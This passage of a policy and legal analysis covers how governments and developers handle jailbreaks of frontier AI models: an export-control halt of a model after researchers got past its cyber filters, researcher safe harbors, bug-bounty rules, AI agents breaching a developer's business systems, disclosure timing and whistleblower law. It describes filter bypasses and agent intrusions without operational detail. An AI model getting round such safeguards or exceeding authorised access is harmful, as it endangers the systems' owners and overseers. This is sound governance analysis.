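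Moussouris did not think this counted as a bypass. The model was helping to find, repair and test flaws, which defenders need to do every day, and she argued that removing that ability would make the model worse at defense. Her expertise makes her view more credible, but Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so others could not check her conclusion.

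Anthropic's own tests support her on the main point. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's first statement made the finding look milder than it was, because it left out this exploit code and described only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

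The NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because the NSA could confirm that the researchers had got past a safeguard without showing that an attacker would gain anything new by doing so. Fox Business reported that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which would be much worse. The government has published no test that supports this, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

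Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. On June 14 a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the controls. More than 100 people signed it, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They wrote that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris noted that her fellow signers had not yet read Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence about how the models compare than about what Amazon found.

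Anthropic also cited its pre-release testing. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that internal and external red teams spent 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's own statement says "thousands of hours in total" and lists the US and UK governments among the testers. Amazon's method was narrow, so it doesn't contradict the claim that testers found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow ones. But the number of hours doesn't measure how many possible attacks the testing covered, and Amazon's researchers found a gap in the filters within two days of the release.

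### Export law as a shutdown power

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The department can send one without first publishing a rule. It relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
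- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a license requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision sets a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and neither gives a company the right to fix a flaw or have a hearing before the order takes effect. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a company can argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that its decision was arbitrary. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

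The order reached ordinary users through the rule on "deemed exports". Under that rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to the foreigner's home country. It is doubtful that a conversation with a model shares technology, since the user receives an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to such access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it. The order also covered foreigners from every country, although section 744.22 concerns only some countries.

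Rozenshtein (2026) offers the government a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Those items may include hacking tools, so some of a model's answers could count as technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to decide the question.

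S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks. He said other agencies did not have to review it. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing group. If CAISI assessed the model before June 12, officials have not released the result.

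### The terms of release

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA rejected its first changes. On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards, but restoring it first makes sense if the concern was who could use the models, because the government could approve a list of organizations but not millions of public accounts.

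Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". He set no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, so another halt could follow even if it keeps its commitments.

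The company had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though that figure doesn't cover other jailbreaks. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine programming, which Fable 5 passes to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that this burdens the people who repair software, while attackers can use foreign models. If Anthropic is right that Amazon's method gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the new filter probably hinders defenders more than attackers.

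### The same facts under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to determine that Fable 5 posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. Amazon's report alone did not show this. He would have needed to argue that the same gap in the filters could expose Mythos-level abilities, and that someone could use them to cause harm above the bill's thresholds.

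Anthropic would have answered that other models, such as GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and anyone can use GPT-5.5. But the bill's exception for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model". Lutnick could have argued that Congress did not want developers to excuse one model by pointing to another.

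Both readings cause problems. If other models don't count, the government can halt one company's product for an ability that its competitors also sell, and attackers will switch to those competitors. If they do count, the first company to release a dangerous ability makes it publicly available, which excuses every company that follows. Congress could let other models count in decisions about an emergency halt, where the question is whether stopping one model would reduce the danger, but not in the regular assessments of a company's precautions.

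The secretary could probably have imposed a provisional order anyway, as long as he gave Anthropic a chance to fix the problem or explained why there was no time. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on June 13, the order could have lasted until July 20, almost three weeks longer than the actual controls. But he would have had to produce his evidence at the hearing. Based on the public evidence, he should have lost, because Anthropic could have shown eight weaker models writing the same exploit code.

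The act might not have prevented the June 12 letter. It limits other federal halts only when they are made "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and Lutnick instead cited the risk of military-intelligence use. Unless the bill's sponsors also limit export controls on access to a model inside the United States, a secretary could send the same letter again.

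Anthropic's draft bill would almost certainly have prevented the halt, since the government would first have had to persuade a federal judge. A judge who saw only the public evidence would have had little reason to find an imminent risk above the bill's harm thresholds. Classified evidence about Chinese access to Mythos might have been more persuasive, but it would have justified restricting particular users, not withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone. The case is favorable to Anthropic's standard because the flaw appears to have been minor, and a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would be a much harder test of that standard.

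| Law or bill | Harm the government must show | Required before a halt | Would it have allowed the June 12 halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No minimum | A letter | Yes, though the legal basis was doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Notice and a chance to cure, unless there is no time | Provisionally, yes; a final order should have failed |
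| Anthropic's draft | The same thresholds | A federal court's approval | Almost certainly not |

None of the three would require the government to try a milder measure first. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the country lacks proportionate remedies for security problems in frontier models. A milder measure was available in June, when Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, which was already running, while it improved the filter. Fable 5 could then have stayed available for other tasks, such as writing essays and making spreadsheets.

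### Finding a flaw in a partner's or rival's model

Amazon told the developer, Anthropic, first, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The shutdown resulted from what Jassy told the government two days after the release, and it is unclear whether he expected that outcome. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to its models through its cloud service, so it had little to gain from the shutdown. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and that some regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

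A partner in Amazon's position might be more cautious next time, either reporting only to the developer or telling its researchers not to test the developer's models at all. Either choice would deprive the government of information it needs, since a cloud company has access to many models and the staff to attack them.

A rival, by contrast, has a financial incentive to report a jailbreak. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $490 million in 18 days. If a tenth of that business moved to a competitor during a halt, the competitor would gain $49 million by making a phone call. Nobody has shown that this happened in June, and Axios did not name the five other companies that called. But officials who act on a private report should know whether the company that made it competes with the developer, and should ask for the same test on that company's own models. This would have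 been useful even with an honest report like Amazon's, because it would have shown on the first day that the problem was not unique to Fable 5.

Anthropic's technical argument has held up well, but on June 12 it did not convince officials, who took it as indifference. A developer that receives a jailbreak report would be safer if it could send the government a written assessment within hours, with comparison tests on other models and a temporary restriction already in place. Few developers can do this for every jailbreak, so they need a way to decide which ones need this response.

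### Reporting since June

Anthropic has since been drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Amazon's finding would score near the bottom for going beyond existing tools and probably low for ease of turning it into an attack, because the researchers had to do part of the work by hand. It might score higher for how easily others can obtain it, since the method resembled ordinary programming requests.

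The company also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These steps change how one developer receives reports, but they don't show whether people are reporting more flaws or fewer. No developer appears to have published comparable counts from before and after June. The severity scale would have been useful even without the shutdown.

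The evidence of change is clearer in how companies release models. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. Moussouris thinks every American developer is now under pressure to make its filters too sensitive, for fear of being the next target.

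Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks it identifies and to share the new safeguards for testing. An outside researcher who privately reports a serious flaw to the company now has to expect that federal officials will hear about it, whereas before June the researcher could reasonably expect the report to stay with the company.

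## Legal protection for outside researchers and employees who report flaws

Suppose a graduate student with an ordinary account finds the water-plant jailbreak before the developer's red team does. She tries it only on a simulated plant, so nobody gets hurt, and the developer would presumably want to know. But she has probably broken the company's terms of service, and she may not know whether she has also broken the law. The developer's own red-teamers have permission to test, but they could lose their jobs for telling the government what they found.

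### What an uninvited tester risks

The most likely punishment for an outside researcher is an account ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Opening a new account can be difficult because some companies also block the user's credit card and email address. Researchers often need the same account for other work, so some try to avoid a ban by choosing milder topics or sharing their results only with close contacts.

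The company could also sue the student for breaking its terms. It would have to prove a loss, and a few hundred questions cost it very little, but she might still have to spend more than a year's stipend on a lawyer.

It is less clear whether she has violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a license-plate database in exchange for money did not violate the act, because he was entitled to use the database and only his purpose was improper. The student also used a service that was open to her, so asking it forbidden questions probably isn't hacking. But the Court left open whether contract terms alone can put part of a computer off limits.

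A researcher would take a greater legal risk if she opened another account after the company had banned her and told her to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had expressly revoked permission. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files is also much closer to ordinary hacking. Developers have already used the word "hacking" broadly. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

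Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian renewed that exemption but rejected a new one for research on bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as account bans, and that an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't solve them. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

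The Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who are testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice might not qualify, because that isn't plainly a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in January 2026 that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Her company had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not yet received it.

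The department can change this policy without asking Congress, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

### Proposals for protected testing and shared reports

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbor under which a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under the hacking law or section 1201, and would waive any terms of service that prohibit their work. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone else's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. A criminal could not escape liability just by claiming to be a researcher, because a court could check afterward whether he had followed the rules.

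The second part of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, which they call a technical safe harbor, deals with account bans. Companies can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal, since both type the same requests. The proposal suggests letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers and give them access under the organization's credentials, with the organization responsible for any misuse. Companies that wanted to keep control over access could instead offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts suspended by mistake.

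*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, a disclosure program at each developer that covers more than conventional security bugs, and a coordination center to pass reports to every company that might be affected. Software has had a similar institution since 1988, when Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center.

A single report can matter to several developers because jailbreaks often transfer between models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed attacks on open models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded in about 88 percent of attempts on GPT-3.5 but only 2 percent on Claude 2. A researcher who finds a flaw in one model can't know which others share it without testing them all, and each test may break another company's terms.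 A coordination center could have the developers run those tests.

### What companies promise researchers

HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Companies that use HackerOne's platform can choose to adopt it. The table compares the safe harbor with two Anthropic programs, a public bounty for security flaws and a separate one for jailbreaks.

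| Question | HackerOne's framework | Anthropic's public bug bounty | Anthropic's jailbreak bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as good faith? | Testing designed to avoid harm, with results used mainly to improve safety or security | Testing only to find and report flaws, with no more access than needed to prove them | Authorized testing by accepted participants |
| Which harmful outputs may a tester elicit? | No list; covers any potential flaw or unintended outcome | None; jailbreaks are out of scope | Answers to a set of harmful biology questions |
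| May she publish? | Not addressed | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Who decides? | Not specified | Anthropic alone judges good faith | Anthropic chooses participants and judges results |

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* would protect the student best, provided that the developer had adopted it and she reported the jailbreak while its program was active. The developer would waive any terms that interfered with her research and promise not to sue her for bypassing its technical safeguards. But the statement does not commit the developer to keeping her account open or restoring it, so an automated system could still ban her before anyone read her report.

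Anthropic changed its public bug-bounty rules in May 2026. The rules exclude jailbreaks from the bounty but ask people to email them to a special address. The safe harbor protects research that follows the program's rules, so it is doubtful whether it covers someone who emails a jailbreak to that address. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. They get free access to a model for testing but must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

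In 2024, after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, OpenAI went further than Anthropic and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. OpenAI's disclosure policy requires researchers to keep details confidential until the company authorizes publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. OpenAI also commissions work from a network of outside red-teamers it selects, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

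Google had a bug bounty but no legal safe harbor in Longpre and colleagues' 2024 comparison. In October 2025 it launched a bounty program for AI products, which pays for attacks such as tricking an assistant into unlocking someone's front door. The program doesn't pay for jailbreaks, which Google wants people to report through the product's feedback form. The water-plant jailbreak therefore fits poorly into the main programs of all three companies, although Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 would suit it if the student had been testing that model.

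Who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith may matter more than how good faith is defined. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over that decision, although it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its rules. A court would probably expect the company to use that discretion honestly, but the researcher would get this protection only after being sued. Longpre and colleagues consider removing such clauses the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. HackerOne takes the same view in its guidance on an earlier framework for ordinary security research. It tells the two sides to look to best practices if they can't agree, and it doesn't allow a company to withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne's AI statement would be stronger if it included both rules.

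### Why a private promise protects only so much

A company can give up its own right to sue and can authorize people to use its computers. Authorization also helps protect them from prosecution, because a hacking charge generally requires proof that the defendant lacked it. But a company can't cancel a criminal charge, and some outputs, most clearly sexual images of children, are illegal even if the company authorized the test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to give clear guidelines for this kind of testing and, where appropriate, legal protection, which may require a statute.

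Third parties haven't promised anything either, so if the student's jailbreak makes an agent reveal a hospital's records, the hospital can sue her even if the developer is grateful. A company that adopts HackerOne's framework promises only to state, if she asks, that she acted in good faith.

Anthropic promises not to report researchers for their research, and in its public bounty rules it promises to keep their names confidential unless the law or a court requires otherwise. After the Fable 5 shutdown, it also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. This doesn't conflict with confidentiality, because the company can describe a flaw without naming the person who found it. But a subpoena could still force it to identify the researcher.

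### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

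Cathedral had worked under Anthropic's bug-bounty program. The fullest account of their dispute is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the program's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had limited its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice.

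The first problem is that the agents got in through business tools that other companies supply. Anthropic said Cathedral turned to these tools after spending days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic's February 2025 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes any system owned, operated or controlled by a third party. Cathedral could argue that Anthropic controlled its own accounts and data inside those tools, and the word "controlled" leaves room for that argument. But Anthropic could not have authorized an attack on the suppliers' own servers. Cathedral was right to notify the suppliers, but doing so did not oblige them to forgive the intrusion.

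The second problem is the amount of data Cathedral accessed. Anthropic's rules allow a tester to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and to access data only by accident. Cathedral could have proved it had access to Slack by listing a few channel names or finding a message that Anthropic had planted for the purpose. If its agents opened salary files and read conversations, they probably went further than the rules allowed. If they captured only enough to identify the kinds of data they could reach, Cathedral has a good defense. The logs would show which happened, but neither company has published them.

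AI agents make the disclosure rule harder to follow. A human tester knows roughly which files she opened, but a company running many agents may have to reconstruct thousands of actions afterward, so Cathedral might have left something out of its report without meaning to. Programs that allow automated testing should require a complete log of the agents' actions, which would protect honest testers as well as the company being tested.

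The rules also barred Cathedral from telling outsiders about a flaw without Anthropic's written permission. A draft of its report reached the *Post* and circulated within the government. Whether that broke the rule depends on what Anthropic had approved by then, which neither side has made public. Cathedral wanted attention and government contracts, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. That is a reason to check its national security claims carefully, but not proof of bad faith, since most security firms hope good research will bring them customers.

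Alex Stamos, who organized the open letter about Fable 5, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

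Stamos's opinion doesn't settle whether Cathedral deserved the safe harbor, because a tester can find something important and still break the rules. Under the policy, Anthropic would make that decision about a company that had just embarrassed it. HackerOne's AI framework would not have helped, because the target was ordinary office software. A neutral reviewer with access to the logs would have been much more useful to both companies.

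### When to publish a flaw

Researchers want to publish partly because companies can otherwise ignore them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub paid for flaws in AI agents but published no advisories and assigned no CVE numbers, the public identifiers that security software uses to look for known problems. People running older versions might never learn that they were exposed. GitHub at first dismissed the report of its flaw as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, but later paid $500 for it.

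Publishing a jailbreak, however, also gives criminals a working method. Suppose a jailbreak causes $1 million of harm a month while only a few criminals know about it, and $10 million a month once it is published. The developer fixes it in one month if the researcher publishes at once, in two months if she sets a three-month deadline, and in twelve months if she never publishes. The table shows the harm over one year for a complete fix and for one that stops only half the harm.

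| What the researcher does | Complete fix | Fix that halves the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method at once | $10 million | $65 million |
| Publishes the method after three months | $2 million | $47.5 million |
| Never publishes | $12 million | $12 million |
| Publishes a summary without the method after three months | $2 million | $7 million |

Publishing the full method after the usual 90 days works very well for a flaw that the developer can repair. If the developer can only reduce the flaw, publishing the method is worse than staying silent, because criminals can use it against the weakness that remains. Publishing only a summary is the best option for flaws that can only be reduced, and it works as well as full publication for repairable ones, as long as the summary puts the same pressure on the developer and doesn't help criminals work out the method.

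That assumption holds better for some flaws than for others. "The model fails when the request is in Zulu" tells readers almost everything they need to reproduce the flaw. They would learn very little about how to do so from "a multistep attack defeats the cyber filter in 12 percent of attempts." The student could usually publish the affected models, the severity, the date of her report and the developer's response. A coordination center could decide whether she should hold back the exact inputs for longer.

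When several companies share a flaw, the slowest to fix it makes it hard to decide when to publish. If three developers fix a jailbreak in one month and a fourth needs six months, publishing after 90 days exposes the fourth company's users for three months. But if publication waits for every company, any of them can delay it by doing nothing. A center could allow one extension to a company that shows real progress, then publish the summary and name the companies that haven't fixed the flaw. It would have to treat old copies of an open-weight model as permanently exposed.

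Anthropic's rules only partly fit this approach. The company supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for its own confirmation. It also asks them to report a shared flaw separately to each affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. But participants in its jailbreak bounty may not disclose a jailbreak outside the program without express consent. A participant whose jailbreak also worked on Gemini would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn Google. Anthropic could remove this conflict by adding one sentence that allows confidential reports to other developers.

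### Employees who report a danger

An employee usually knows more than an outside tester, including what managers did with test results, but also has more to lose. In 2024, former OpenAI employees revealed that the company had asked departing staff to agree not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

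California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting violations of the act or specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Reports of such dangers are protected even if the company has broken no law. The employees need reasonable cause for their belief, but they don't have to be right. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem.

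If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report, and brief their directors at least once a quarter.

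The red-teamer in the water-plant example would probably have this protection. Her job is to assess dangerous failures, and she measured how often the model could take over a plant on its own. If the product manager ignored her, she could send her report to the attorney general. The law would be less useful if the model could only help a human attacker, because SB 53 doesn't count that kind of hacking as a catastrophic risk.

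The law's main weakness is that it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, people who work for outside testing firms, or an engineer on the billing team who reads about such a risk in a shared folder. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer if she reported a violation, such as the company breaking a promise in its framework, but probably not if she reported a danger the company could lawfully ignore.

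SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to the press or post online. According to 凤凰网, an Anthropic employee resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused the company on X of handling dangerous technology irresponsibly, including by relying on ordinary commercial software. Cathedral's agents got in through such software about a month later, so the warning was reasonable. But even if the employee had worked on safety, SB 53 would have protected a letter to the attorney general and not the posts.

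New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law partly makes up for this. It protects current employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A billing engineer would therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and suppliers' staff, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. It could therefore protect a red-teamer at an outside firm, but not a student who found a flaw outside work.

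Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a developer's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the failure broke no law. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an AI system, and it would bar employers from making workers waive these rights. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

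The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, protects neither outside researchers nor employees who report flaws. Members of the public could report incidents to the Commerce Department, but a researcher who did so could still lose her account or face a lawsuit over the testing behind her report. The bill might also weaken SB 53's protection for employees. If it displaced California's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, reporting a violation of those rules would no longer earn an employee protection, and she would have to show that the flaw itself posed a substantial danger to the public.

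## Protection for developers and assessors who find and report flaws

Suppose the company in the water-plant example wants to tell the government about the jailbreak its red team found. The state laws don't require it to report the jailbreak, and officials or the plants' owners could later use the report against it. A safe harbor for developers would reduce these risks so that companies test harder and report more. This safe harbor is harder to design than one for outside researchers, because the developer built the flawed model and earns money from it.

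### What to protect, and from whom

A law that protects only the report would keep the company's filing out of court, but the owners could still obtain the red-teamer's original notes and question her about the 12 successes in 100 attempts. The company would be no worse off for having told the government, and the victims would still have all the evidence they would have had without the filing. But the company would have little new reason to test, because testing creates the most damaging documents and the law would not protect them.

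Legislators could instead protect the underlying facts, so that nobody could use the success rate against the company however they learned of it. A company might then protect an embarrassing memo by attaching it to a report. In the 1990s, more than twenty US states passed environmental laws that made companies' internal audits privileged or gave companies immunity for violations they reported. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed such laws.

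Immunity for the conduct itself gives companies the strongest reason to report a flaw, but it also lets a company knowingly release a flawed model and escape liability by reporting the flaw. Suppose fixing the filter before release would delay the launch by a month and cost $80 million in profit, while releasing the model with the leaky filter would cause $100 million of harm on average. A company that must pay for the harm would fix the filter first. If a report makes it immune, it would save the $80 million by launching on schedule, filing the report the same day and fixing the filter a month later, and the water plants would bear the loss.

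It also matters whom the protection binds. Waiving SB 53's $1 million penalty costs victims nothing, but it would matter little to a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit. Immunity from lawsuits is worth far more to the company, but it leaves victims unable to sue for compensation. Confidentiality keeps information about the flaw from the public, which is easy to justify for the exact inputs of a working jailbreak but much harder for the fact that a company knew about the jailbreak for six months.

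Most safe harbors also set conditions, and jailbreaks fit the usual ones badly:

| Condition | Purpose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt report | Lets officials act early | The company delays deciding that it has found anything |
| Repair | Stops the harm | No filter blocks every attempt, so either nobody qualifies or any filter will do |
| No repeat | Stops a company from reporting the same flaw every year | A reworded attack counts as a repeat, which penalizes a thorough red team |
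| No serious harm | Keeps disasters outside the safe harbor | Protection depends on whether a criminal happened to use the flaw |

### Confidentiality, redactions and honest mistakes

California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from its public-records law. Developers may also redact the documents they publish, which a California State Senate press release described as a way to protect intellectual property. They must explain their redactions and keep the removed text for five years. These rules don't stop the attorney general from using a report in court, or plaintiffs from demanding the company's copy.

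California's legislature found that more information about companies' internal research would benefit public trust, according to AGORA's text of SB 53, which is a reason to keep redactions narrow. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing similar wording in OpenAI's federal proposal, warned that categories such as trade secrets and proprietary information can cover almost anything. It recommended giving someone the job of deciding disputes over redactions and having a regulator hold a complete copy.

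The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require the licensed assessors of the largest developers to send their full reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer could redact the public version only as far as reasonably necessary. If the department or a participating attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the department's under secretary for AI security would have 30 days to review it. An assessor could not request a review, even if the developer had redacted the assessor's main finding.

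The bill exempts assessors' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but not developers' incident reports. It does require the department to restrict those incident reports to staff who need them, and an existing exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of their content. State attorneys general who opted in would also hold copies, and the federal exemption doesn't mention state public-records laws.

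The bill gives developers some protection for honest mistakes. It forbids a developer to *knowingly* publish an inaccurate statement in its report on a new model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception adds little, since a statement is rarely both knowingly false and made in good faith. But the knowledge requirement does help a company whose testers break a filter after the report comes out. If the company had honestly measured a 99 percent success rate for the filter, the later finding wouldn't make that report a violation, though repeating the figure in the next model's report would be one.

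A developer would get no immunity for reporting a flaw, even if its report led to a penalty or an emergency order.

### Immunity and licenses for assessors

The bill gives much stronger protection to its licensed assessors, the independent verification organizations. Nobody could sue these organizations over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

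The definition of willful misconduct comes from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The definition requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, without justification and in disregard of an obvious and very large risk. An assessor that followed the bill and the department's rules could not meet it. Victims also could not demand the assessor's documents until a court had ruled on any motion to dismiss, though they might get some by suing the developer.

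If the attack on the water plants destroyed $1 billion of equipment but hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the assessor even if it had found the jailbreak and deliberately hidden it. Some protection makes sense, because an assessor with fifty employees could never pay $1 billion and might not find an insurer. But that justifies immunity only for honest mistakes, not for lying, so Congress should extend the exception to property damage.

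The immunity also doesn't clearly cover false alarms, which may be where an assessor needs it most. It covers losses from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, so an assessor who misses a disaster has clearer protection than one who gives a mistaken warning. Suppose the assessor warns the government about the jailbreak, the secretary halts the model for 45 days, and the warning turns out to be wrong. No risk has materialized, so the developer could try to recover its $1.2 billion in lost revenue from the assessor. A court would probably protect a warning that the law required, but the bill should include that protection explicitly.

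The immunity also wouldn't cover a test that broke into another company's systems and did $5 million of damage, because that amount is far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. A specialist red team working as a subcontractor would take on all the assessor's duties, but the bill doesn't clearly give the team the assessor's immunity.

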